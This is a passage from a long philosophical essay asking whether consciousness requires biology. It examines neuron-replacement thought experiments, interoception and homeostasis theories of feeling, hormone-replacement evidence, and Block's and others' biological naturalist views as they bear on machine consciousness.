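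Noise causes more trouble for the dancing argument. Chalmers suggests keeping the backup circuit running on the same inputs as the neurons. But if each circuit has its own random events, their states will diverge. During binocular rivalry, for example, the neurons might be in the state for the left eye's picture while the silicon is in the state for the right eye's. The person would notice a flip between them, but they would also notice a flip between two living circuits in those states. To avoid this, the backup has to copy every chance event in the neurons until the moment of the flip, and use its own random numbers only afterwards.

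The test for noticing a change also becomes statistical. Suppose someone is asked repeatedly whether the colour has just changed, and wrongly says yes 2% of the time when nobody touches the switch. In 1,000 answers, that gives about 20 mistakes, with a standard deviation of about 4. If the silicon is equal in distribution to the neurons, about 20 of 1,000 answers given just after a flip should also be yes. If 60 were, the silicon would almost certainly not be a match.

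The arguments also apply to a silicon synapse that uses a pseudorandom generator, as long as the generator leaves the odds and correlations unchanged. So if the arguments work, they count against both the view that consciousness needs brain chemistry and the view that it needs true chance. They don't show that a brain could do without variability, because a synapse that released its average amount every time would give the brain a different functional organisation, and Chalmers's principle would no longer apply.

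### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Ned Block thinks replacement arguments beg the question. As Godfrey-Smith reports the objection, even if new hardware made no difference to behaviour, it wouldn't follow that experience stayed the same, because that is what the two sides disagree about.

Chalmers relies on a further premise to get from the same behaviour to the same experience, which is that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a large change in experience. Block's objection challenges that premise. Everyone known to satisfy it has a living brain, where chemistry and function normally change together. If experience depends on the chemistry while judgements depend only on function, replacing neurons with chips would change a person's experience without changing their judgements about it.

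Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, takes a similar view of the dancing argument. He doesn't find it absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain were exactly the same.

Joe's reports may also deserve no more trust than those of the fully silicon copy. People who doubt that the copy is conscious already think it would sincerely claim to see bright red while experiencing nothing. Chalmers can answer that Joe is conscious, whereas if the doubters are right, there is nobody in the copy to be mistaken. That difference doesn't show that a conscious person's judgements stay accurate when half of the brain is silicon.

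Chalmers offers his arguments only as reasons for thinking one view more plausible than another. Block's charge would be fair if they were meant as proofs. Chalmers grants that an opponent can believe in fading qualia and accept the consequences. The main consequence is that a thoughtful person could reason faultlessly, be completely wrong about a vivid experience, and have no way of finding out. That gives someone undecided a reason to favour functionalism, but someone who already has strong grounds for thinking that experience depends on chemistry could accept this consequence.

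### Could anything but a neuron do a neuron's job?

Godfrey-Smith objects to an earlier step. He says the philosopher Rosa Cao persuaded him that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate doesn't make sense. Functional similarity comes in degrees, and any change of material will change something, such as a signal's timing by a millisecond. These differences add up as more neurons are replaced, both inside the brain and in behaviour. He sees no reason to assume that experience would stay the same.

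Small errors can add up if they are all in the same direction. If every artificial synapse had a release probability of 0.31 instead of 0.30, the error would be hard to detect at any one synapse but could matter across thousands. Errors in random directions would mostly cancel out.

A functionalist can reply that a brain doesn't stay exactly the same over time either. Three cups of coffee may change a person's synapses more than a good replacement would. Godfrey-Smith doesn't accept that noise makes a rough match good enough. He points out that neurons change as they operate, so small differences compound over time, and he counts the role of noise as another functional difference between living and artificial systems. But engineers could add noise to an artificial synapse and make its odds of transmitting a signal change with use, and how closely they could match a real synapse is a practical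 question.

Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) gives reasons to think the replacements couldn't match real synapses very closely. One of her examples is nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use as a signal. Neurons make it when they need it instead of storing it in vesicles, and it diffuses through cell membranes, so it can act at many places in nearby cells, whether or not a synapse connects them.

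A chip with inputs and outputs only at its synapses would neither make nitric oxide gas nor respond to it. Engineers could add a gas supply and a sensor, but in a real neuron nitric oxide acts on molecules throughout the cell, which then affect other molecules. Each process the engineers copied would have further effects to copy, and they might end up building something very like a neuron. Block mentions similar difficulties, including transmitters that spread slowly through the fluid around cells and molecules that pass directly from one neuron to another. He sets these aside to argue about the case in which replacement succeeds.

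Even nerve impulses may do more than carry signals. Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels proposed in 2023 that some impulses protect the neuron that fires them. When a neuron uses too little energy, harmful oxygen compounds can build up inside it, and firing uses up the surplus energy. They supported this mainly with computer models, one of which reproduced changes in the firing of a fruit fly neuron. A chip has no such metabolism to protect, but neighbouring neurons respond to an impulse whatever caused it, so the chip would have to simulate that metabolism to fire at the right times.

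These examples show how much a simple chip would leave out, but not which of the missing effects matter to experience. An artificial heart doesn't release the hormone that a real heart uses to help control blood pressure, but we know that pumping blood keeps the patient alive. Nobody knows what a neuron has to do for someone to see red. Perhaps nitric oxide matters only because it affects the timing of neurons' firing. Chalmers lets chips communicate digitally once they have replaced neighbouring neurons, so a number could represent the level of gas between them. Real gas would be needed only where chips met living tissue.

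Godfrey-Smith suggests that a chip might leave out the way nervous systems combine signals at synapses with large-scale electrical rhythms, a combination he conjectures is central to experience. He describes an experiment in which flies saw two objects flickering at different rates. They usually attended to the larger one, and their brain activity matched its flicker. When researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller object more interesting, a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second synchronized with that object's flicker instead.

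This links the rhythm to attention, which may or may not involve experience in a fly. If the rhythm also affects when neurons fire, it is part of the functional organisation, and a good replacement has to reproduce it. Godfrey-Smith himself allows that an artificial system with the right properties might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as an animal.

Even if Cao is right that only a neuron can do all of a neuron's work, Chalmers's principle could still be true. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with only systems made of neurons, glia (the brain's support cells) and the like being able to be conscious, because the laws of nature may not let other materials have the right organisation. Brain chemistry would then be necessary for consciousness, but only because nothing else could do its job.

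### How far has real replacement gone?

By 2026 researchers had built some of the parts needed for such a replacement, but nobody had replaced a conscious person's neurons with artificial ones that performed all the same functions.

A visual implant is the closest real case to the thought experiments. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues described a woman, blind for 16 years, whose visual cortex they had implanted with 96 electrodes for six months. When they passed current through the electrodes, she saw points of light and could recognise some letters. Like Haugeland's demon, the implant stimulated living neurons, but those neurons still signalled to one another with ordinary transmitters.

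Artificial synapses can respond to real neurotransmitter too. In 2020 Scott Keene and colleagues placed dopamine-releasing cells on a device made of conducting plastic. The dopamine reacted at the surface and caused a lasting change in the device's conductivity, much as past activity can strengthen a synapse. The cells came from a rat tumour and were growing in a dish, so the device was not replacing a synapse in a brain.

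Brett Kagan and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach, growing about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip and connecting them to the video game Pong. With feedback about hits and misses, the neurons got better at keeping the ball in play. The paper's title uses "sentience" to mean responding adaptively to sensory input, which doesn't require feeling anything.

The woman's reports are good evidence that she saw something. They show that an electrical device can cause an experience in a living brain, but they don't show that a device can replace the neurons the experience depends on. Also, even if each of the implant's 96 electrodes had replaced 1,000 neurons, that would be only about one in every 900,000 of the brain's neurons. A biological naturalist could say that any loss of experience was too small to notice.

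Larger implants wouldn't settle the matter either. If an implant exactly preserved the functional organisation of the part it replaced, the patient would say that everything looked normal. Chalmers thinks such a report would be hard to dispute seriously, but someone who believes in fading qualia expects the same report, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. Having the operation oneself wouldn't help, because the preserved organisation would also produce the patient's private conviction that nothing had changed. If a patient did say that colours had faded, a functionalist could answer that the implant must have changed how the brain worked, since otherwise the patient could not have said so.

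## Does feeling require hormones and a living body?

Replacing every neuron in a brain with a chip would leave the rest of the body in place, including its glands, gut and heart. Some scientists think feeling begins with the body. If they are right, an artificial copy of the brain alone might lack something consciousness needs.

### From chemistry to emotion to consciousness

Thagard argues that what a network of neurons computes depends on what each neuron does with its inputs, which cells can affect which others, and how long the effects last, and that molecules change all three. Proteins inside a neuron carry out chains of reactions that simple artificial neurons lack. Hormones and nitric oxide can affect neurons without a synapse, and so can glia, which release glutamate when a wave of calcium spreads through them.

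Oxytocin increases feelings of social bonding, another hormone sets off the stress response, and drugs for depression and anxiety act on serotonin, dopamine or GABA. Thagard infers from these examples that emotional consciousness probably doesn't come from the brain's electrical activity alone, which leads him to the view that human consciousness is tied to human brain chemistry.

There is good evidence that chemistry changes the brain's computation, but that isn't enough to show that feeling requires hormones. Thagard complains that most models of the mind leave hormones out, yet a program can track a hormone level as a number, as the man in the Chinese Room did with his dial. To rule out feeling in such a program, Thagard would need evidence that hormones contribute something to feeling besides their effects on cells. The effect of antidepressants on mood isn't such evidence, because the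 drugs also change brain activity.

Thagard accepts that the brain might have evolved with purely electrical pathways, and that software might one day do for computers what emotions do for people. He doubts that software will do this, mainly because the loops between neurons, hormones and the immune system may be too complicated to program. That is a practical obstacle, and it applies only to consciousness like ours.

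### Nerves without insulation

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has proposed a more direct link between body chemistry and feeling. *Interoception and the origin of feelings* (Carvalho and Damasio, 2021) traces feelings to unusual features of the nerves that sense the inside of the body. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025) gives a fuller account.

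Most of the nerve fibres used for seeing, hearing and moving have a fatty wrapping called myelin. It speeds up impulses and keeps most of the chemicals in the surrounding fluid away from the fibre. Many fibres that report on the body have little or no myelin. In mammals, about 80% of the fibres in the vagus nerve, which connects the brainstem to the heart, lungs and gut, have none. Singer and Damasio describe how this lets the body's chemistry act on the nervous system:

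1. Molecules from nearby cells, or from the blood, reach receptors along the length of a bare fibre.
2. They shift its voltage slightly, often too little to cause an impulse. The shift can still travel along the fibre and change how much transmitter it releases.
3. Vagus fibres carry signals to the brainstem, which forms a map of the state of the organs.
4. The barrier that normally separates the blood from the brain has gaps near some of the regions involved. At one gap, neurons detect poisons in the blood and can make the animal vomit.

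The body therefore affects these nerves continuously and by degrees, while a fibre with myelin mostly carries all-or-nothing impulses. Singer and Damasio think feelings arise because the body and the nervous system mix in this way. The nervous system also affects the body. *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* points out that it can respond to an injury both by producing pain and by changing the body's chemistry to reduce that pain. It has no such control over a tree that the person sees.

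Singer and Damasio suggest that bare fibres also influence one another through electric fields, but nobody has confirmed this in the nerves that sense the body. It is also unclear why direct contact with chemicals should produce a feeling. *Interoception and the origin of feelings* says that these features plausibly explain why feelings are subjective. But some of the nerves that help control blood pressure lack myelin too, and people don't normally feel their blood pressure.

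According to a review of his book *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux describes similar interactions between body chemistry and neurons without mentioning feelings. Damasio and Carvalho (2013) acknowledged in *The nature of feelings* that nobody had fully identified what it takes for a map of the body to produce a feeling.

Chemistry has a specific role in this account because it is what the nerves detect. But a machine could also get graded signals from chemical sensors. Singer and Damasio object that digital computers imitate such signals poorly and inefficiently, and they see more promise in analogue devices. Their objection is therefore more an argument against present computers than an argument that feeling requires a living body.

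### Staying alive

Seth's positive case for biology starts from the idea that perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. The brain also makes guesses about the body, mainly to control it. Suppose it expects a body temperature of 37°C and the signals indicate 38°C. If it only needed to know the temperature, it should move its estimate towards 38°C. But to keep the body alive, it should keep expecting 37°C and make the body sweat until the signals match.

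Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel different from sights. Vision is mostly for finding out what is there, so we see objects in space, while emotions are for controlling the state of the body, so they feel good or bad.

This much requires only regulation, and Seth accepts that a physical robot could have its own form of homeostasis, which means keeping conditions such as temperature or energy within safe limits. But it would lack autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing, such as a cell, continually rebuilds its own parts and boundary.

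Seth argues that in living things the two are continuous, since the neurons that help regulate the body also keep themselves alive. He draws on the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how things that resist disorder continue to exist. In this theory, the surprise of a sensory signal is −log₂ p, where p is its probability. A signal with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1, and one with a probability of one in 1,000 has a surprise of about 10. Free energy is never lower than surprise, so keeping free energy low keeps surprise low. On this theory, both correcting a wrong guess and keeping a cell intact reduce free energy.

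Researchers still disagree about what that comparison means, and Seth says his case is not conclusive. The link between regulation and feeling good or bad is plausible, but it doesn't show that feeling requires cells to rebuild themselves. Liver cells also rebuild themselves, apparently without feeling anything. Even if regulation and this self-production are continuous in animals, experience might depend on only one of them.

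Blocking part of the rebuilding doesn't seem to stop an animal perceiving and learning, at least for a while. In the 1960s Bernard Agranoff and colleagues injected goldfish with puromycin, which stops cells making proteins. The fish still learned to avoid an electric shock, but a few days later they had forgotten. Nobody knows what the fish felt, and Seth could reply that their metabolism never stopped.

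If Seth is right, consciousness needs life, but not necessarily human chemistry. He says living systems might not have to be based on carbon.

### Staying in balance

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms also connects feeling with homeostasis, but his requirements are less demanding. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), he argues that feeling registers departures from balance in situations where automatic responses may not be enough. He doesn't think thermostats are conscious, and he notes that people regulate their blood pressure without feeling it.

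Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, use the example of a burning building to illustrate how growing uncertainty about meeting a need feels bad and shrinking uncertainty feels good. People normally breathe without thinking about it. In thick smoke, automatic breathing is no longer enough, and they feel that they are suffocating. If the feeling eases as they move towards a door, they have reason to keep going.

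Needs also have to feel different from one another. Suppose someone in the fire scores 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If they felt only a total of 16 out of 20, they could lower it by getting away from the flames and still die from lack of oxygen.

Solms cites children born with almost no cerebral cortex as evidence that feeling is this basic. They smile, laugh, cry and prefer some toys and tunes to others. He concludes that feeling arises in the upper brainstem. The children can't describe what they feel, but their behaviour is hard to explain if feeling needs a cortex. This evidence has no bearing on whether feeling needs particular molecules.

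Solms admits that a creature could conceivably keep track of its needs without feeling anything. He answers that vertebrates happen to do it by feeling, much as they happen to walk on legs although other ways of getting around are possible. This is a reasonable answer about animals, but it leaves open whether a machine that kept track of its needs would do so by feeling.

Damasio and Solms both hold that slow chemical changes play a part in feeling, since hunger and thirst arise when the body goes out of balance. Neither account requires these imbalances to be random.

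### People who take replacement hormones

Hormone replacement is a rough test of these ideas. A healthy gland adjusts its output to the time of day and to events, while a tablet supplies the same dose whether the day is calm or frightening.

In Addison's disease, the adrenal glands make too little cortisol. Without treatment, people become exhausted and often low in mood, and an infection can make their blood pressure collapse and put them in a coma. Most patients take hydrocortisone, which is cortisol in tablet form. Some instead take prednisolone, a steroid that the body doesn't make. People on either drug are fully conscious, although many still complain of tiredness.

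Healthy adrenal glands release cortisol in pulses, about once an hour. In 2018 Konstantinos Kalafatakis and colleagues tested whether the pulses matter by blocking cortisol production in 15 healthy men and giving them the same total dose in different patterns. None of the patterns made the men unconscious, but the pattern affected how well they recognised emotions in faces, slept and performed on a memory task, and how their brains responded to emotional images.

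A severe lack of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, slows thinking, lowers mood and, in rare cases, causes a coma. Daily tablets reverse this for most people while keeping the hormone at a nearly constant level. Half of a dose is still in the body after about a week, so the level falls by only about 9% between tablets. Perhaps 5–10% of patients still feel tired or low when their blood tests are normal, and doctors disagree about why.

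A change in the level of sex hormones can affect mood more than the level itself. In 2017 Peter Schmidt and colleagues studied 12 women whose severe mood symptoms before their periods had stopped once a drug shut down their ovaries. The researchers then gave them oestrogen and progesterone for three months. The symptoms returned in the first month and faded in the second and third, although the doses stayed the same.

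The pituitary gland controls several other glands, so people with a damaged pituitary may need to replace cortisol, thyroid hormone and sex hormones. Doctors don't normally replace oxytocin, which the pituitary also releases. In 2023 Cihan Atila and colleagues gave the drug MDMA to patients who lacked vasopressin, a closely related pituitary hormone. MDMA usually raises oxytocin and makes people feel warm towards others, but the patients' oxytocin barely rose and they reported much weaker effects than healthy volunteers.

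Hormones and their timing clearly affect mood and feeling. But people lose consciousness only when a hormone shortage is bad enough to upset basic functions such as blood pressure or body temperature, which suggests that these hormones are enabling conditions for consciousness. Treated patients still have the hormone but mostly lack its natural rhythm, so their cases are better evidence about variability than about chemistry. They count strongly against the idea that consciousness depends on the normal rise and fall of any of these hormones.

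### People with little feedback from the body

If feelings are perceptions of the body, people who get fewer signals from it should feel less emotion. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann reported this in 25 men with spinal injuries. The men injured highest on the spine, who had lost the most sensation, described the largest drop in anger and fear. Later studies mostly found little or no loss of emotion. But even people paralysed from the neck down get signals from their organs through the vagus nerve, which doesn't pass through the spinal cord.

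Surgeons used to treat stomach ulcers by cutting the vagus nerve below the diaphragm. Their patients stayed conscious, but the operation spared the nerve's branches to the heart and lungs and the nerves in the spinal cord. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control the heart and blood vessels degenerate, so a shock no longer makes the heart race. In 2001 Hugo Critchley and colleagues found that such patients had slightly weaker emotional feelings than other people.

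Solms notes that patients whose insula and prefrontal lobes are destroyed still report feelings and are unusually emotional. Some researchers had expected losing the insula to abolish feeling, because it receives much of the brain's information about the organs. Solms takes these patients as further evidence that feeling arises in the brainstem.

No patient has lost every signal from the body, because the blood still carries hormones to the brain. Even a total loss might not settle whether feeling requires a body. People who have lost an arm often go on feeling it, and a person whose brain expects signals from the body might likewise go on feeling the body after the signals stopped. These cases count against the view that feelings closely track incoming signals, but they are compatible with the view that feeling depends on the brain's expectations about the body.

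### Machines with something to lose

In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots with something like feelings. The robots would be made of soft materials full of sensors to detect damage anywhere, and they would have to keep themselves within safe limits. Man and Damasio reasoned that a machine has something at stake only if it can be harmed.

Others have tried simulating hormones. *Every 28 Days the AI Dreams of Soft Skin and Burning Stars* (2025) gives language models written instructions based on hormonal cycles. *A Hormone-inspired Emotion Layer for Transformer language models (HELT)* (2026) assigns each of six hormones a number between 0 and 1. It represents stress, for example, as high cortisol and adrenaline with low levels of hormones linked to pleasure.

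Even a functionalist has little reason to think these simulated hormones produce feelings. In a person, cortisol raises blood sugar, restrains the immune system and affects cells throughout the brain. A number that only changes what a program writes plays very little of that role, even if it is called cortisol. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) distinguishes variables that a text merely describes from those that determine whether a machine can keep working, such as the charge in its battery. By that standard, a robot with a failing battery is more plausibly in need than a chatbot that has been told its cortisol is high.

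In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, propose mortal machines, which can enter states they can't recover from and which nobody resets. For example, a simulated agent might have to collect a resource to keep its eyesight. The main goal is to build machines that cope with new situations and care for others.

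Some evidence suggests that regulation can produce caring behaviour. Sanyal (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Yoshida and Man in which simulated agents helped a partner when the partner's distress disturbed their own regulation. Information about the partner's need alone was not enough to make them help. This explains why the agents helped, but doesn't show that they felt anything.

Solms and colleagues go further and argue that their own program could feel. It controls an agent with three separate needs in a simulated world. The program cannot directly access the state of the agent's simulated body and has to infer it from limited signals, so it can be wrong about what the agent needs.

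Solms and colleagues predict that the agent will keep returning to a place where it gets signals that used to accompany relief, even after the relief stops. Zebrafish similarly return to a place where they have received cocaine, and many scientists take this as a sign of feeling. But Solms and colleagues admit that a machine with no feelings and a faulty sensor would pass the same test.

Solms and colleagues therefore rely on how the agent works. Its states are good or bad from its own point of view, they differ in kind, and the most pressing one gets priority. They say that a state with these features simply is a feeling. But they define each feature by what it does, so someone who doubts that function is enough for experience can accept the description and still deny that the agent feels. Solms earlier admitted that a creature could conceivably do this without feeling, which leaves room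 for that reply.

The program is deterministic, so it always runs the same way from the same starting state. Its estimates of the agent's needs can still be uncertain, because uncertainty requires only missing information. If the agent feels, then feeling doesn't require hormones or randomness.

A functionalist could accept this in principle, though many would expect consciousness to require more than three needs and a way of ranking them. A biological naturalist would say that the agent's needs are as simulated as its world. When the agent "dies", the computer goes on running as before. Solms and colleagues suggest that Seth has conceded that homeostasis would be enough for artificial consciousness. But Seth only allows for homeostasis in physical robots, and he adds that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense.

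In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Seth, show how much such verdicts depend on which level of description matters, from outward behaviour to the whole organism in its environment. In their worked examples, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions about theory and evidence. Machines with needs would divide opinion in the same way. The soft robots that Man and Damasio proposed would come closer to Seth's requirement than any simulation. A robot that also kept rebuilding its own parts might meet it, even without hormones.

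## Could the chemistry matter even if the computation stayed the same?

Drugs and hormones that change experience probably also change what the brain computes, so their effects can't show whether the chemistry contributes anything to experience beyond its role in the computation. Ned Block thinks it might, and argues in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026) that most theories of consciousness treat the biology as irrelevant without giving a reason.

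### Role and realizer come together

Block contrasts consciousness with fragility. Glass breaks easily because its molecules are disordered, and cast iron because it is full of tiny cracks, but both are fragile because fragility depends only on the role these structures play. Block thinks consciousness may also depend on what physically plays the role.

Every being we are confident is conscious carries out certain computations with electrochemical signals, so we can't tell from these cases alone whether consciousness depends on the chemistry. Similarly, if everyone who recovered from an illness had taken the same medicine in the same red capsule, their recoveries wouldn't show whether the capsule mattered. We would dismiss the capsule because we know a lot about capsules and medicines, but Block thinks we have no comparable knowledge about consciousness.

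In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block said that we can judge whether an alien is conscious only by extrapolating from ourselves. We could extrapolate from our computations, or from the "subcomputational" processes that carry them out. He sees no reason to favour either and gives each a probability of 50%.

Whether consciousness depends on computation or on the mechanism behind it affects which other beings seem likely to be conscious. An advanced AI system may perform computations like ours through different mechanisms, while an insect shares our kind of mechanism but has a much simpler mind.

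Block's view is about mechanisms rather than materials. He told Carroll that neurons might work with different ions, or perhaps even with silicon, as long as the mechanisms were similar. An abacus works the same way whether it is made of wood or iron, but a pocket calculator uses a different mechanism even when it gives the same answers.

Schwitzgebel gives a reason to think biology is less than 50% likely to matter. Intelligent aliens made of many different materials have probably evolved, and it would be a strange coincidence if only those built like us were conscious. Block could reply that aliens made of other materials might still have similar mechanisms. But the more kinds of mechanism he accepts, the harder it is to explain why a computer's mechanism is the wrong kind.

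### What comb jellies suggest

Block considers electrochemical processing the most promising mechanism. Signals are mostly electrical within a neuron and chemical between neurons, so the brain keeps converting between the two. Block finds this puzzling because a purely electrical system seems simpler, and he looks to evolution for a clue.

Comb jellies are sea animals whose nervous system, at one stage of life, seems to be entirely electrical except where it connects to sense organs and to the parts that move the animal. Genetic research in 2023 suggested that their lineage was the first to branch off from that of all other animals. Block regards them as an evolutionary dead end, because animals with electrochemical nervous systems became far more complex and eventually included us. He speculates that electrochemical processing may have led to consciousness.

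The evidence for this is thin. Block acknowledges that newer research may contradict the 2023 result. Comb jellies have also survived for more than 500 million years, so they are not an evolutionary failure. They differ from insects and mammals in many ways besides their synapses. Their neurons also make peptides that probably act as chemical signals, so their nervous system may not be purely electrical.

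Chemical synapses may also have helped animals simply by improving the brain's computation. Block discusses two possible advantages, learning and inhibition, but notes that some electrical connections can inhibit neurons too. If chemical synapses made animals better at learning, and better learning led to consciousness, evolution would have taken the same course even if functionalism is true.

Like Thagard's case for chemistry, Block's proposal doesn't depend on randomness.

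### Where is the mechanism?

The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) sums up the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's reaction to Block as "Where's the mechanism?" Block says that if biology is essential, explaining why will take a breakthrough. The post asks what problem this breakthrough would solve and how anyone would recognize it. A muscle needs its molecular machinery to pull, but a motor can pull without it. Block would need to say what electrochemical signals do for consciousness that another mechanism couldn't.

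He mentions changes in the mixture of ions around neurons, but accepts that the particular ions are not essential. If the mixture matters because of how it changes and what those changes do, then it too matters for its role, only at a smaller scale.

Block expects the objection that an ion channel can be described as a tiny computer that takes in a voltage and puts out a current. He replies that if we keep moving to lower levels of description, we must eventually reach something that isn't a computation, unless the physical world consists of information at the most basic level.

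The blogger SelfAwarePatterns thinks the answer depends on what counts as computation. On a broad definition, computation is common throughout biology, but on a definition based on commercial computers, perhaps nothing in biology computes. The blogger suggests that the real disagreement is about which level matters. Christian de Weerd, in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, points out that most biological views can be versions of functionalism in which finer details matter.

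One of Block's own examples shows the difficulty. People who do sums by imagining an abacus tend to make mistakes involving fives, while people who use ordinary decimal arithmetic more often make mistakes in carrying. The mistakes show that the two groups work differently, but a functionalist would say that they use different methods and so carry out different computations. A functionalist can count any difference in mechanism that affects what someone does as part of the computation, so Block can rely only on differences that never affect behavior.

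### A dilemma for biological naturalists

Klatzmann and Doerig turn this difficulty into a dilemma. They divide biological naturalism into two types, according to whether it claims that biology allows information processing that nothing else could do.

On the Type A view, a machine could process information exactly as a conscious brain does and still not be conscious. For example, an electrical circuit and a set of water pipes can both work as an AND gate, which outputs yes only if both inputs are yes. On this view, a physical difference like that between wires and pipes can decide whether a system is conscious.

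Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support the idea that chemistry matters even when the computation stays the same. Researchers ultimately rely on reports and other behaviour to tell whether someone is conscious, and a patient with a perfect replacement chip would say and do the same things whether or not experience had vanished. A similar objection applies to theories in which feedback loops are essential to consciousness, because a network without loops can give the same outputs as one with them.

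Type B says that biology does make special information processing possible. This is testable, but its defenders have to show both that some feature of this processing is unique to biology and that consciousness depends on it. Researchers have linked consciousness to the way a neuron's branches combine their inputs, for instance, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't combine inputs in the same way. Other features may be very hard to build into a machine, but it isn't clear that they matter for consciousness. A brain can need a feature to do something that a machine does without it, as when a calculator adds whole numbers without living cells.

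Type B is also compatible with computational functionalism, because consciousness might depend only on the right information processing, and it might be that only living things can do that processing. Both views could be false if consciousness depends on something other than computation that isn't unique to life.

### What Block could say in reply

Klatzmann and Doerig accept that Type A could be true even though nobody could test it. Block can add that the denial of Type A is also untestable, because both sides expect the patient with the chip to report no change. Functionalism may be simpler, but its simplicity isn't experimental evidence for it.

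He could also argue that we could use a good theory to learn about differences in experience that reports don't reveal. Block told Carroll about a possible real case, which the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin first described. Two kinds of light-sensitive cell in the eye, which help us tell red from green, normally contain different pigments. One inherited fault puts the first pigment in both kinds of cell, and another puts the second pigment in both. Either fault alone causes colour blindness, but someone with both would have the pigments swapped. Given certain assumptions about how these cells connect to the rest of the visual system, that person would see red where others see green. They would still call blood red and grass green, because they learned the words from other people.

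Ordinary reports might miss this difference. But swapping the pigments also changes which neurons respond to red light, so the processing changes along with the chemistry. Nobody has yet found a way to test the assumptions about the connections.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has suggested a way to test biological views by comparing species. If consciousness requires some biological feature, animals without that feature should lack signs of consciousness, such as certain kinds of flexible learning. De Weerd illustrates this with the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's proposal that consciousness requires warm blood. If a cold-blooded animal passed all the learning tests, that would count against the proposal, though Humphrey might reject the tests.

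It would be hard to test whether signs of consciousness go along with electrochemical processing by comparing animals, because almost every animal with a nervous system has it. De Weerd notes the same problem for metabolism, which all animals share. Even a perfect match between a feature and the signs of consciousness wouldn't show that machines need the feature to be conscious. For example, Humphrey thinks warm blood matters because it makes nerve signals faster and steadier, but a machine could achieve that in another way.

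### The storm inside a cell

Some philosophers and scientists take positions between Block's and ordinary functionalism. Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) starts with what physicists call the molecular storm. Inside a cell, heat keeps water molecules moving, and they constantly hit the much larger protein molecules from all sides. Parts at this scale are always moving, unlike the parts of an ordinary machine, which stay still until something pushes them.

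Random molecular jolts move proteins, and cells use chemical energy to make some of these movements more likely than others. Suppose each jolt moves a protein one step along a track, forwards with a probability of 0.6 and backwards with a probability of 0.4. After 100 jolts, the protein will be 20 steps ahead on average.

Godfrey-Smith argues that a machine made of very different materials could copy what a living system does only coarsely, because so much of the detail depends on the system's chemistry. Random chemical events are part of how a living system works, not just faults to correct. But this random activity is equally strong in liver cells and bacteria, and it continues during dreamless sleep. It may be necessary for a living brain, but it can't explain why that brain is conscious at some times and not at others.

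### Rhythms across the brain

Large-scale electrical rhythms change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, distinguishes them from the firing of individual neurons, which a computer can copy more easily. The rhythms come from ions moving back and forth across cell membranes over large parts of the brain. They affect when neurons fire, and the firing affects the rhythms.

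Brain rhythms might still be a by-product, like the hum of an old computer. There is some evidence against this: people did better on memory tasks when researchers applied a weak current to the scalp to make a slow rhythm more synchronised. Simple rhythms occur in jellyfish-like animals that are probably not conscious, so rhythms alone are unlikely to be enough for consciousness. But bees, flies and octopuses have rhythms that are similar to those in people and also change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention.

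Godfrey-Smith also makes a more speculative suggestion based on everyday experience. A person's mood, energy, bodily feelings and surroundings all contribute to how things feel at any moment. He thinks this resembles a brain in which many influences alter existing large rhythms.

A program can represent these rhythms, but Godfrey-Smith says that isn't the same as having them in the machine. In his view, an artificial system would need something like cell membranes, and the sizes and shapes of its parts would have to affect its rhythms. He doesn't claim that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in consciousness, so his view is closer to Type B. The memory experiments support the idea that rhythms affect how the brain works, but not that representing a rhythm would be inadequate.

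### A computation that is hard to separate from its material

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru call their position biological computationalism. They think the brain computes, but not by running something like software on something like hardware. Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) gives their account of three features of this kind of computation:

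1. It is hybrid. Separate events, such as nerve impulses, happen within continuously changing voltages and chemical concentrations, and each affects the other.
2. Its scales are inseparable. Ion channels, neurons, circuits and the whole brain affect one another so closely that no clear line divides the computation from the machinery.
3. Its energy supply shapes it. The brain has little energy to spend, which affects how it learns and what activity it can sustain.

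An engineer can replace a laptop's memory chip without changing what the program does, but in a brain, as Chandaria and colleagues summarise the view, changing activity at one scale changes the whole computation. Milinkovic and Aru don't think this kind of computation requires carbon. They think a machine made of something else might be conscious if it computed in the same way, but larger versions of today's digital systems might not be.

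This answers part of the objection to Block by identifying which features of biology might matter. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinkovic and Aru haven't fully shown that these features are part of what consciousness is, rather than just how it happens to work in animals. Milinkovic and Aru point out that experience is unified and changes with context, and that the brain's connected scales could help explain this, but a system could be unified in other ways.

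The second feature also seems to be a matter of degree. In the simulated lobster circuits, synapses could vary greatly in strength without disturbing the rhythm, as long as other settings compensated. So a change at a small scale doesn't always make an important difference at a larger one.

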